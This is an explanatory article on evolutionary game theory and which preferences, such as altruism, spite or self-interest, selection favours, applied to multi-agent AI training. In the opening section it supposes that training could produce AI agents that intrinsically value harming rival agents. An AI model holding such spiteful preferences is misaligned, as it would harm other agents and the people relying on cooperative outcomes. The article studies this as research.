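# What preferences multi-agent training selects for, and whether it enforces coherence

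## What does it mean to say that training selects preferences?

Evolutionary game theory studies how traits spread through a population when each member's success depends on what the others do. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain animal conflict. Economists later used it to ask where preferences come from, and the same question now arises for AI. Developers train some AI agents by letting them play, trade or fight with one another, and they keep or reinforce the agents that score well. An agent trained this way may care about its score, or about something else that happened to go with a high score during training.

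To keep these possibilities apart, we distinguish fitness from subjective preferences. Fitness is the payoff that determines which agents the process copies or reinforces. In biology it is number of offspring, and in training it is reward or win rate. An agent's subjective preferences are the outcomes the agent itself acts to bring about.

*From Teleology to Evolution*, by Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt, analyses a trust game that shows how preferences can differ from fitness. A lender first decides whether to trust a borrower. Suppose that a lender who refuses earns 0.5 and the borrower nothing. If the lender trusts, the borrower can repay, which leaves the lender with 1 and the borrower with 0.6, or keep everything, which leaves the lender with 0 and the borrower with 1. A borrower who cares only about money keeps everything. Suppose she also has a conscience, a number subtracted from her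 satisfaction, but not from her money, when she cheats. If that number is above 0.4, she repays. If it is below 0.4, she keeps everything, as she would with no conscience. Her fitness is still the money, so the conscience affects it only by changing what she does. Selection works through behaviour, so it cannot act on differences between preferences that never show up in behaviour.

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, describes a developer who trains several agents together and copies only the one with the highest score. An agent can then win by raising its own score or by lowering everyone else's. Suppose it scores 40 and its rivals score 45. If it gives up 5 points to lower each rival's score by 15, it finishes on 35 against their 30, and the developer copies it. Fitness here means finishing first. An agent that harms its rivals to finish first has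 preferences that match its fitness, but training could also produce an agent that values the harm for its own sake, because the two behave alike in this contest. The difference would appear later, for instance on a joint task where rank doesn't matter. Macé and colleagues present this as a theoretical possibility, without experimental evidence.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton) defines altruism as intrinsically valuing improvements in other agents' fitness, and spite as intrinsically valuing reductions in it. A chess player who takes an opponent's queen to win is not spiteful by this definition, because the capture is only a means to winning.

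### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

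A best response is an action that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is therefore the best response to either action. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the other's. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, although both players would earn 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. Cooperation is the efficient strategy here, meaning that no other strategy earns more when both players use it.

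Evolutionary stability carries the idea over to populations. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the concept into wide use in 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002). Imagine a large population of defectors who meet in random pairs, and let a small share ε of cooperators appear among them. A defector meets another defector with probability 1 − ε and a cooperator with probability ε, and so earns on average

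(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 5 = 1 + 4ε.

A cooperator earns (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × 3 = 3ε, which is less than a defector earns. The cooperators die out, so defection is evolutionarily stable. In a population of cooperators, a few defectors earn 5 − 4ε while the cooperators earn 3 − 3ε, so the defectors spread until nobody cooperates.

An evolutionarily stable strategy must meet a slightly stricter condition than a Nash equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a game in which two players earn 2 each if both choose the first of two actions, and 1 each otherwise. If everyone chooses the second action, nobody gains by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But newcomers who choose the first action do as well against the residents as the residents do, and earn 2 when they meet each other, so they can take over. An evolutionarily stable strategy S must therefore be a best response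 to itself, and if another strategy T does equally well against S, then S must do better against T than T does against itself.

### The indirect evolutionary approach

In the calculation above, the agents had no preferences. Each cooperated or defected, and selection acted on that behaviour. If we instead give every agent its own preferences over the four outcomes, and use the numbers in the table only for fitness, we get models with three steps. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) states these steps as a chain: preferences shape behaviour, behaviour determines fitness, and fitness governs which preferences spread.

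Suppose an agent cares as much about its partner's payoff as about its own. It values mutual cooperation at 3 + 3 = 6, an outcome where only one of them cooperates at 5, and mutual defection at 2. In the first step, it cooperates whatever its partner does, since 6 beats 5 and 5 beats 2. In the second, its behaviour earns fitness from the original table, 3 when it meets another agent of its kind and 0 when it meets a selfish agent, which defects. In the third, the types with higher average fitness become more common. The agent's own valuations don't count here, so although it values being exploited by a defector at 5, the encounter adds nothing to its fitness. Güth and Kliemt (1998) write in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach* that choices in such a process "are not motivated by objective evolutionary success", even though that success depends on them.

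In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a spiteful agent that subtracts its partner's payoff from its own would defect, just as a selfish one does. This game alone could never separate the two, and a population that evolved on it might contain any mixture of them.

The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this way of modelling in 1992. Gary Becker, Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank had explored related ideas earlier, but *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) credits Güth and Yaari with the most influence on the formal work that followed. Economists had usually taken preferences as given, but Güth and Yaari looked for the preferences that would be evolutionarily stable. In their example, two players knew each other's preferences, and a taste for reciprocity was stable.

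The models usually assume that behaviour adapts faster than preferences do. Agents first reach a Nash equilibrium given their own preferences, and selection then acts on their fitness in that equilibrium. A preference is stable if its holders have higher fitness in such equilibria than any small group of newcomers with a different preference.

In the older, direct approach, selection acts on strategies rather than on preferences. Alger and Weibull point out that a stable strategy must then be a best response to itself in terms of fitness, so a population that plays one behaves just like a population of self-interested agents. This can change when selection acts on preferences, because an agent with preferences adjusts its behaviour to whomever it faces. If others can see what an agent wants, they may change how they treat it. The gain from that change, called the commitment effect, can make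 a preference for something other than fitness more successful than self-interest.

Training can select for preferences other than self-interest only if there are other agents. Alger and Weibull observe that self-interest is stable against every preference that would lead to different behaviour when an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and the agent perceives its situation correctly. For example, an agent that learns by itself to climb stairs gains nothing from wanting anything other than to climb them well. This argument no longer holds once the agent's payoff depends on what others do.

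### Self-play and population-based training

Two training methods put AI agents in this position. In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Because its opponents are copies, they improve as the agent does, so it always has a rival near its own level.

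In population-based training, a developer trains many agents at once and periodically replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. Each agent can also learn from its own games between replacements. Reward then reinforces particular behaviours within an agent, while comparison between agents determines which agents' parameters are kept.

Population-based training resembles the evolutionary models fairly closely, since types compete and the successful ones multiply. The word "selection" applies more loosely to self-play, where there may be just one network, which the algorithm changes a little at a time, and no rival mutants in the biological sense. In either case, the theory applies only if something inside the agent works like a preference, guiding its behavior across many situations, and training changes it according to the reward it brings.

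It is uncertain how training would select preferences in a neural network. Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities. An agent might pick up rough motivations early in training, such as a tendency to harm others in certain circumstances, which later develop into a lasting goal. The order of its training tasks would then matter a great deal. Alternatively, early training might have no lasting effect, so that the final goal depends only on which solutions score best and which kinds of solution are easiest for the network to learn. Macé and colleagues call it "very unclear" how an AI's goals will relate to the training environments that developers choose. A theorem about which preferences earn the most fitness therefore describes a pressure on the agent, and experiments are needed to find out how much that pressure shapes a given network.

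### Content and coherence

So far, "preference" has meant anything that guides choice, but economists usually require more. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) starts from an agent that can compare any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. Under certain conditions, a utility function can describe this ranking by giving more preferred options higher numbers. These numbers describe what the agent chooses, and the agent need not know them or calculate with them.

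For choices under risk, the standard conditions are the axioms of expected utility theory, which go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. They apply to preferences between gambles, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Completeness requires that, for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity rules out outcomes of infinite weight. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C, perhaps with only a tiny chance of C, must be exactly as good as B. Independence requires that an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C. This must hold for any C and for any coin, however biased, that can land either way.

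An agent that satisfies all four has coherent preferences. It acts as if it had one utility function and were maximizing that function's expected value, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Well-meaning agents can easily break these rules. Suppose a tutor cares only about her three pupils, Ann, Ben and Cara, and prefers one timetable to another if it gives most of them more time. Timetable X gives them 3, 2 and 1 hours, timetable Y gives them 1, 3 and 2, and timetable Z gives them 2, 1 and 3. She prefers Y to X because Ben and Cara gain, Z to Y because Ann and Cara gain, and X to Z because Ann and Ben gain. Her preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity, and no assignment of numbers to the three timetables can represent them. Someone could charge her a small fee for each switch and lead her around the circle indefinitely, a scheme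 philosophers call a money pump.

A fisher in Alger's article is spiteful but, unlike the kind tutor, coherent. She shares a lake with a neighbour and values her own fitness minus half of his. An outcome that gives both of them 16 is worth 16 − 8 = 8 to her, and one that gives her 15 and him 10 is worth 15 − 5 = 10, so she would give up one unit of her own fitness to take six from him. A single number ranks every outcome for her, and if she judges gambles by the average of that number, she satisfies all four axioms.

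The subject therefore divides into two questions: what the selected preferences are about, and whether they are coherent. Answering one does not settle the other. The standard models of preference evolution can answer only the first, because they assume that every agent has a utility function. In the framework that Alger and Weibull use to organise the field, the competing types are utility functions, and a mutation replaces one with another. Such models can show that selection favours an altruistic utility function over a selfish one, or a spiteful one over both, but not that it favours having a utility function at all.

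## Why would selection favour altruism or spite over self-interest?

An altruistic or spiteful agent can do better than a self-interested one when others see what it wants and treat it differently as a result. This gain is called the commitment effect. The idea comes from the study of bargaining and predates the evolutionary models.

### Gaining by binding oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he announces that he will go no higher, the seller has little reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he would refuse it. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept, so the buyer gains by making some of his own options worse.

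The bet helps only if the seller sees it. If the bet is secret, the seller might hold out for $19,000, and the buyer would lose the house. The sale also fails if the seller has already made a binding promise to take no less than $19,000, because no price can then satisfy both commitments.

A person's character can make a threat credible, as a bet can. Schelling remarked that a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A negotiator can also hand the decision to an agent with incentives of its own. For example, an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a person settling the case alone, because the company must carry out such threats to keep its reputation for later cases.

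Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, applied the idea to people's tastes. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but a reputation for blushing is an advantage where people need to trust each other. Frank's model explains tastes by how they help people solve problems that require committing to actions that will look unattractive later.

The trust game from the previous section works this way if the lender can see whether the borrower has a conscience. Without one, she would keep everything, so the lender refuses her and she earns nothing. If her conscience is strong enough, she gets the loan and repays it, earning 0.6 even though she could have kept the full 1.

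Frank later developed this into a theory of emotions as commitment devices. In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) rejected the game-theoretic model behind that theory and asked how much of the theory could survive without it. The evolutionary models below don't depend on the answer, because they contain only preferences that guide behaviour and that others can see, not emotions.

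### A game with altruists and spiteful agents

The standard example comes from Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*. Two agents, i and j, each choose a number, a_i and a_j. Agent i's fitness is

a_i(k·a_j + 1 − a_i),

and agent j's is the same with the labels exchanged. The constant k sets how the agents affect each other. When k is 0.5, they could be colleagues on a joint project, each choosing how hard to work, and each one's work is more productive the harder the other works. When k is −1, they could be two firms that sell the same product and have no costs. Each chooses how much to produce, the market price is 1 − a_i − a_j, and the formula gives the firm's profit.

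Each agent maximizes its own fitness plus α times the other's. An egoist has α = 0, an altruist has a positive α and a spiteful agent a negative one. If agent i raises its action slightly, its utility changes at the rate

1 + k·a_j − 2a_i + α_i·k·a_j.

The first three terms are the effect on its own fitness. The last is the effect on its partner's fitness, multiplied by the weight it gives to that. The best response is the action at which this rate is zero:

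a_i = [1 + k(1 + α_i)a_j] / 2.

Agent j's best response has the same form. Both conditions hold together in the Nash equilibrium, where

a_i = [2 + k(1 + α_i)] / [4 − k²(1 + α_i)(1 + α_j)].

To find the stable weight, we need the action that would earn agent i the most fitness once its partner has reacted. The best-response formula shows that when i raises its action by one unit, j changes its own by r = k(1 + α_j)/2 units. Each unit of j's action changes i's fitness by k·a_i. So i's fitness is highest where

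1 + k·a_j − 2a_i + r·k·a_i = 0.

Compare this with the condition for i's best response, in which the last term is α_i·k·a_j. In a population where everyone has the same weight, a_i equals a_j, and the two conditions agree exactly when α = r. An agent in a Nash equilibrium takes its partner's action as fixed and ignores the partner's reaction. Giving the partner's payoff a weight equal to r makes up for this, because the agent then chooses the action it would have chosen had it counted the reaction. Putting α = k(1 + α)/2 and solving gives

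α = k / (2 − k).

This is the evolutionarily stable weight that Possajennikov (2000) found in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*. It has the same sign as k. The table gives the resulting fitness in the two examples.

| | k = 0.5 | k = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable weight α | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| Each of two egoists | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| Each of two agents with the stable weight | 0.469 | 0.094 |
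| An agent with the stable weight, facing an egoist | 0.446 | 0.120 |
| An egoist, facing an agent with the stable weight | 0.465 | 0.090 |
| Highest fitness two agents can reach with equal actions | 0.500 | 0.125 |

In the colleagues example, a few altruists appear in a population of egoists. An altruist works harder because its effort helps its partner, and the partner then works harder too because its own work has become more productive. The altruist earns 0.446 and its egoist partner earns 0.465. But nearly all egoists are paired with each other and earn 0.444, less than the altruists, so altruists spread. Once altruists are common, they earn 0.469 with each other, while an egoist paired with one still earns only 0.465.

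Selection favours less altruism than would be best for everyone. Two agents who cared as much about each other's payoff as about their own would each earn 0.5. But an egoist among them would earn 0.510, so egoists could invade. As k approaches 1, so does the stable weight on the other's payoff, and payoffs approach the best possible.

For the two firms, k is −1. Egoist firms each produce 1/3 and earn 0.111. A firm with weight −1/3 produces more than that, since extra output lowers the price its rival receives. The rival sees that it faces an aggressive competitor and cuts its own output to 0.3, while the spiteful firm produces 0.4. The price falls to 0.3, so the spiteful firm earns 0.12 and the rival 0.09. Because the rival cut its output, the spiteful firm earns more than either firm would if both were egoists.

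Spite therefore spreads among egoists, and it makes both firms poorer. When both are spiteful, each produces 0.375, the price drops to 0.25 and each earns 0.094. If only one firm went back to self-interest, it would earn even less, 0.09. The choice between the two preferences is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with spite as defection. Each firm earns more by being spiteful, whichever preference the other has, but both would earn more if both were egoists.

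The result depends on which preferences the model allows. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) reports that Bester and Güth considered only weights between 0 and 1. They found that altruism was stable for positive k and pure self-interest for negative k. Spite appeared once Bolle and Possajennikov, both in 2000, allowed negative weights. Self-interest had seemed stable only because the model excluded the spiteful preferences that could beat it.

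A stable weight resists newcomers, but a population won't necessarily reach it. Heifetz and colleagues proved that a population converges to the stable weight, k/(2 − k), when k lies between −0.4 and 0.5 and is not zero. They assumed only that the starting population contains every weight from −1 to 1, in any proportions, and that types with higher average fitness grow faster than types with lower fitness. Both examples in the table lie outside the proof's range, 0.5 only just, so we know that their weights are stable but not that every such starting population converges to them.

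### Complements and substitutes

In this game, the sign of k determines whether a higher action by one agent helps or harms the other, which economists call a positive or negative externality. It also determines how the other wants to respond. If a higher action by one makes the other want to raise its own, their actions are strategic complements. If it makes the other want to lower its own, they are strategic substitutes. In general, whether altruism or spite evolves depends on this response rather than on the externality, but the game can obscure this because k controls both.

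Heifetz and colleagues give a rule for whether selection favours altruism or spite, which covers any small distortion of an agent's preferences in a large class of games with smooth payoffs. The rule multiplies three signs: whether a higher action by the partner helps the agent, whether the partner raises its action when the agent does, and whether the distortion leads the agent to raise its own. Selection favours the distortion if the product is positive and its opposite if the product is negative. With altruism, the third sign always equals the first, because an altruist raises its action when that helps its partner and lowers it when that does harm. These two signs cancel, so the result depends only on the partner's response. Selection favours some altruism if the partner responds to a higher action by raising its own (the actions are complements), and some spite if the partner lowers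 its own (they are substitutes).

An arms race shows the difference. Suppose each of two states chooses a level of arms and has fitness

1 + a_i(0.5·a_j + 1 − a_i) − a_j.

The more arms one state has, the more useful arms are to the other, so the actions are complements. Because of the last term, though, each state loses from the other's arms at all the levels considered here. The partner reacts as before, so the derivation above still gives a stable weight of +1/3. Egoist states arm to 0.667 and earn 0.778 each, while states with the stable weight arm to 0.5 and earn 0.875. An altruistic state arms less because its weapons hurt its neighbour, and the neighbour then arms less in response. Even when facing an egoist, an altruist with the stable weight earns 0.785, more than the 0.778 an egoist earns against another egoist.

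The opposite combination occurs when two housemates share a kitchen. Cleaning helps both of them, but the more one cleans, the less the other needs to. An altruist cleans more and the other housemate responds by cleaning less, whereas a spiteful housemate cleans less and the other makes up part of the difference. Selection would therefore favour some degree of spite here.

Bester and Güth had already linked the evolution of altruism to complements and substitutes in the 1994 working-paper version of their article. Possajennikov (1999), in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, added that the relevant response is the one the partner makes given its own evolved preferences. Whether actions are complements can therefore depend on the preferences that selection has produced, as well as on the payoffs that define fitness.

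Selection can also favour distortions other than altruism and spite. In Heifetz and colleagues' version of the same game, agents care only about their own payoff but may misjudge it. The true return to an action contains the constant 1, and an agent may believe the constant is larger or smaller. The population becomes overconfident whether k is positive or negative. The stable error is about 9% of the true constant when k is 0.5 and about 5% when k is −0.5.

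The sign rule explains why. An overconfident agent always takes a higher action. This makes the partner raise its own action when k is positive and lower it when k is negative, and both responses help the agent. Selection favours any trait that moves the partner's action in a direction that helps the agent, and a false belief can do this just as well as concern for others. If we saw only that the colleagues worked harder than egoists would, we couldn't tell whether they were altruistic or overconfident.

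### Distorted preferences in almost every game

These examples use particular payoffs and distortions. In *What to Maximize If You Must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002) studied a more general class of games, in which actions vary continuously and payoffs are smooth. Each agent maximizes its fitness plus some distortion, which could be altruism, spite, a concern for status or anything else that varies smoothly in strength. They found that in almost every such game, and for almost every kind of distortion, some amount of it gives an agent higher fitness than none when its partner is an egoist. "Almost every" means, roughly, that a game and a distortion picked at random would have this property with probability one.

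In this argument, a distortion has two effects on an agent's fitness. The direct effect is the fitness the agent loses by not playing its best response. The indirect effect is the change in fitness caused by its partner's reaction. Because fitness peaks at the best response, a small distortion directly reduces fitness very little, while the partner's reaction grows in proportion to the distortion.

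In the colleagues' game, the loss from altruism grows faster than the gain. An altruist with weight 0.1 who faces an egoist gains 0.0015 from the egoist's extra effort and loses 0.0003 by working harder than is best for itself. Doubling the weight to 0.2 doubles the gain to 0.0030 but roughly quadruples the loss, to 0.0011. At a weight of 1, the loss is about twice the gain, and the altruist earns 0.429, less than the egoists around it. So the argument supports only moderate distortions, and in this game only towards altruism, because a small amount of spite would make the partner work less and leave the agent worse off.

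If types with higher fitness grow faster, then a population will therefore not settle into a state where everyone simply maximizes fitness. Near such a state, an agent with a small distortion in the right direction would have higher fitness than the egoists, so its type would spread. The theorem doesn't identify which preferences win or show that the population settles down at all. Determining either requires the payoffs of a particular game and a list of the distortions that can arise.

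Heifetz and colleagues used this result to challenge a well-known argument in economics. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 defended the assumption that firms maximize profit by appealing to selection. They argued that firms that failed to maximize profit would lose out to more profitable rivals, so the survivors would behave like profit maximizers even if no manager had tried to maximize profit. This argument assumes that a firm aiming at something other than profit earns less profit. But the spiteful firm above earns 0.12, which is more than its egoist rival's 0.09 and more than the 0.111 it would have earned as an egoist.

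This undermines Alchian and Friedman's argument less in competitive markets, which they were writing about. If thousands of farmers sell wheat, none of them will plant less because one neighbour is spiteful, so the spiteful farmer gives up profit and gains nothing. The commitment effect works only when other agents' reactions matter. The selection argument for self-interest is therefore stronger where each agent is too small to influence anyone than where a few agents watch each other closely.

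The theorem also leaves out some kinds of game. The Prisoner's Dilemma in the previous section has only two actions, and only a large enough distortion changes which one is better. An agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight below 1/4 defects whatever the partner does, as an egoist would. Heifetz and colleagues also exclude infinitely repeated games. These usually have many equilibria, and the effect of a distortion can depend on which one the agents play.

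### What the results assume

The commitment effect requires agents to react to each other's preferences. In the two-firm example, suppose the rival doesn't know that it faces a spiteful firm and keeps producing 1/3. The spiteful firm then produces 0.389 and earns 0.108, less than the 0.111 it would have earned as an egoist, because its spite makes it overproduce and the rival doesn't cut its output in response.

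The rival can learn to cut its output without knowing that the other firm is spiteful, though. Suppose the two firms meet repeatedly, and each chooses its best response to what the other did last time. After seeing an output of 0.389, the egoist cuts its own from 0.333 to 0.306. The spiteful firm then expands to 0.398, the egoist cuts to 0.301, and they approach 0.4 and 0.3, the outputs they would have chosen if they had known each other's preferences. Heifetz and colleagues offer this as one reason to assume that agents play an equilibrium even when they cannot see each other's preferences. The argument relies on the models' usual assumption that behaviour adapts faster than preferences. Agents in training also adapt to each other's play, but the same reward signal may be changing their behaviour and preferences at once, so it isn't obvious that the assumption holds for them.

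Partial knowledge weakens the effect without removing it. Heifetz and colleagues showed this for overconfidence. With k at 0.5, the stable error is 9% of the true constant when agents always see each other's types, about 4.5% when they see them in half their encounters, and zero when they never do. In another version of the model, agents can send false signals about how confident they are, but larger lies reduce their payoff more. Some overconfidence still persists, and agents appear more overconfident than they are.

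Equilibrium play is also a strong assumption. The egoist firm cuts its output when it faces a spiteful rival because it always chooses the most profitable response to what the rival does. A firm committed to producing 1/3 against any rival would not cut its output, so spite would gain nothing against it. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that once a model allows such fixed actions, the weight k/(2 − k) is no longer the only evolutionarily stable strategy.

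The result again depends on which preferences are possible. In the Bester–Güth game, each agent gives a fixed weight to its partner's payoff, whoever the partner is. An agent whose preferences depend on its partner could act spitefully towards spiteful agents and cooperate with its own kind, a tactic known as the secret handshake. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that such agents could invade a spiteful population, because spiteful agents have much lower fitness than they would if they cooperated with each other.

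## What changes when agents cannot see each other's preferences?

In most of the models so far, agents knew what their partners wanted, and only a few kinds of preference could arise. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya dropped both restrictions in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). Their agents can have any preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and a single parameter sets how often they can see each other's preferences. Only efficient behaviour is stable when agents always see each other's preferences, but when they never do, a population can be stable only if it behaves as self-interested agents might.

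### A model with every possible preference

Agents from one large population meet in random pairs and play a game with finitely many actions, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoff table gives their fitness. An agent's preferences are a utility function, which can assign any number to each combination of actions. One agent may want to maximize its own fitness, another its partner's, and a third may not care what happens.

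Before acting, each agent sees its partner's preferences with probability p, called the observability, and otherwise sees nothing about its partner. Either way, it knows how common each preference is in the population. The agents play a Bayesian–Nash equilibrium, in which each does what is best by its own preferences given what it knows. An agent that sees its partner's preferences responds to that partner, allowing for the chance that the partner cannot see its preferences in return. An agent that sees nothing responds to the average behaviour of the population.

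Dekel and colleagues test whether a configuration is stable, where a configuration is a mixture of preferences together with the equilibrium the agents play. All the preferences present must earn the same average fitness, or some would already be dying out. A small group of newcomers with a different preference then enters, and the residents keep treating each other exactly or nearly as before. The configuration is stable if no such group can earn more than the residents, whichever equilibrium the two groups play when they meet.

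In the model, newcomers who earn exactly as much as the residents may stay. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, explain that the model has to allow this because some newcomers always behave just as the residents do, and so earn the same. The theorems therefore show which behaviour can last, but usually not which preferences produce it.

### The secret handshake

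Suppose everyone defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, earning 1 each instead of the 3 that mutual cooperation pays. Preferences are fully visible, so p = 1. A few newcomers arrive who are indifferent among all outcomes. Every action is a best response for them, so they may defect against the residents and cooperate with each other. The residents have no reason to change, because the newcomers treat them as other residents do. A resident earns 1 in every encounter. If the newcomers make up a share ε of the population, each of them earns

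(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 3 = 1 + 2ε.

The newcomers spread, so defection is unstable.

Robson (1990) named this tactic in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, a study of agents with fixed strategies rather than preferences. In Robson's model, mutants carry a signal that does not itself lower their payoffs. Against anyone without the signal, they play as the residents do, but among themselves they switch to a better equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, a later mutant could copy the signal and then defect, earning 5 from every cooperator it fooled. Agents cannot do this in Dekel and colleagues' model, where a visible preference is always the true one.

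The handshake works against any inefficient outcome, so Dekel and colleagues conclude that with full observability every stable outcome is efficient. This undercuts the earlier results on altruism and spite. In the two firms' market, newcomers could match the spiteful residents' output of 0.375 when facing them but produce only 0.25 when facing each other. The newcomers would then earn 0.125 each among themselves, compared with 0.094 for the residents. The altruistic colleagues, who earn 0.469 each, are vulnerable to newcomers who work harder with each other and earn 0.5.

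The stability test favours newcomers because it counts the equilibrium in which indifferent agents cooperate with each other, even though they have no reason to. Newcomers that want to match their partner's action, and like mutual cooperation best, would have a reason. They would defect against defectors and could cooperate with each other. But they would also defect against each other if each expected the other to defect. So the handshake shows only that newcomers can displace an inefficient population, not that they will.

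The efficient outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual cooperation. Unconditional cooperators cannot sustain it, because a defector earns 5 against them. Residents can sustain it if they prefer to defect unless they are certain that their partner will cooperate, and are indifferent between the two actions when they are certain. They can then cooperate with each other and earn 3 each. A newcomer that defects even occasionally meets defection and earns at most 1 against them, and a newcomer that always cooperates earns at most 3. Neither does better than the residents, so cooperation is stable even though it is not a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game.

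This arrangement breaks down easily. If wary agents sometimes cannot see their partner's preferences, even a very rare defector makes them uncertain enough to defect against every partner whose preferences they cannot see.

### Hidden preferences

When p = 0, an agent's preferences cannot change how others treat it, so the commitment effect disappears. Every agent faces the same average behaviour, and its fitness depends only on how well its own action does against that average. If another action would do better, newcomers who like that action will take it and spread. Stable outcomes must therefore be Nash equilibria of the fitness game.

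In the two-firm example, a self-interested newcomer to the spiteful population wants to produce less than the residents do. If the residents can see this, they produce more, and the newcomer earns less than they do and dies out. If they cannot see it, they keep producing 0.375. The newcomer then produces 0.3125, earns 0.098 compared with the residents' 0.094, and spreads.

Hidden preferences also rule out the handshake, because newcomers cannot recognise each other. A strict Nash equilibrium, in which any player who switched actions alone would earn strictly less, is therefore stable at p = 0 even if everyone's payoff is low, as in mutual defection.

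Ely and Yilankaya (1997), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, showed that selection on hidden preferences leads to a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game. Their result concerns the population's behaviour as a whole. If an equilibrium requires each of two actions half of the time, half of the agents could always prefer the first action and the other half the second, without any of them caring about fitness.

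In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) studied societies that divide into subgroups to play, in which types with higher fitness grow faster. They found that when agents cannot see each other's preferences and there are many subgroups, self-interested preferences are globally stable in a large set of environments, meaning that the population approaches them from a wide range of starting points. These preferences are also locally stable in essentially any standard environment, meaning that the population returns to them after small disturbances.

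A simple example suggests why the number of subgroups matters. Suppose an agent gives up 1 unit of fitness to reduce its partner's fitness by 6. In a society of two pairs, the other three agents lose an average of 2 each, so the harmful agent ends up ahead of their average. In a society of a hundred pairs, it falls behind, because the other 199 agents lose an average of only 0.03 each.

These results give self-interest only a weak advantage. In a large population with hidden preferences, a self-interested agent earns at least as much as any other, because it always chooses the action that earns the most against the population's average behavior. An agent with different preferences earns just as much if it takes an equally good action. Spiteful agents persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, because they defect too. But in the two firms' market, a newcomer whose spite is hidden overproduces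 and earns less than the self-interested firms. So when preferences are hidden, selection removes spite only if the agents also play games in which spite leads to a worse action.

Preferences other than self-interest can keep an equilibrium stable when self-interest cannot. One of Tu and Juang's games works like a choice between two roads. A driver earns 1 if the chosen road is open and 0 if it is blocked. Agents from a second population earn 1 if they leave both roads open and 0 if they block either one. When both roads are open, self-interested drivers are indifferent between them. But if a handful of newcomers in the second population block one road, every self-interested driver prefers the other. So whatever the drivers did before, some tiny group of newcomers can shift the behaviour of them all. Drivers who simply like the first road stay on it, so their behaviour is stable, although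 their preference earns them no extra fitness.

### When agents sometimes see each other

Some results for full and zero observability still hold when observability changes slightly. Dekel and colleagues found that a stable outcome in which everyone takes one definite action must be efficient when p, the probability of observing an opponent's preferences, is close to 1, and must be a Nash equilibrium when p is close to 0. An outcome that is both efficient and a strict Nash equilibrium is stable at every p. If the residents always take the efficient action, newcomers lose by doing anything else against them and cannot do better among themselves than the residents do.

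An inefficient strict equilibrium is stable when agents never see each other's preferences (p = 0), but Dekel and colleagues showed that it can become unstable when p is above zero, however small.

To see how, suppose newcomers attempt the handshake at p = 0.1. They play as the residents do unless they recognise a fellow newcomer. When two of them meet, both recognise the other in 1% of cases, only one does in 18%, and neither does in 81%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if only one recognises the other, it cooperates and gets 0 while its partner defects and gets 5. Each newcomer is equally likely to be on either side of this, so a failed handshake pays 2.5 on average, which is still more than the 1 that residents earn. Two newcomers who meet therefore earn an average of

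0.01 × 3 + 0.18 × 2.5 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.29,

and they earn 1 against residents, so they spread. For any p, the average is 1 + p(3 − p), which is above 1 whenever p is above zero.

The same can happen in a coordination game, where both agents want to take the same action. Suppose two hunters earn 3 each if both hunt a stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. If they split up, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 2, because it has all the hares to itself. Hunting hares is a strict Nash equilibrium, since a hunter who switches to the stag alone gets 0 instead of 1. In another coordination game, two agents choose between technical standards. They earn 2 each if both use the better standard, 1 each if both use the worse one and 0 if their standards differ. The table gives the average fitness of two newcomers who attempt the handshake with each other when the residents are at the worse equilibrium,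 where they earn 1.

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.29 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Stag or hares | 1.02 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Technical standards | 0.83 | 0.75 | 2.00 |

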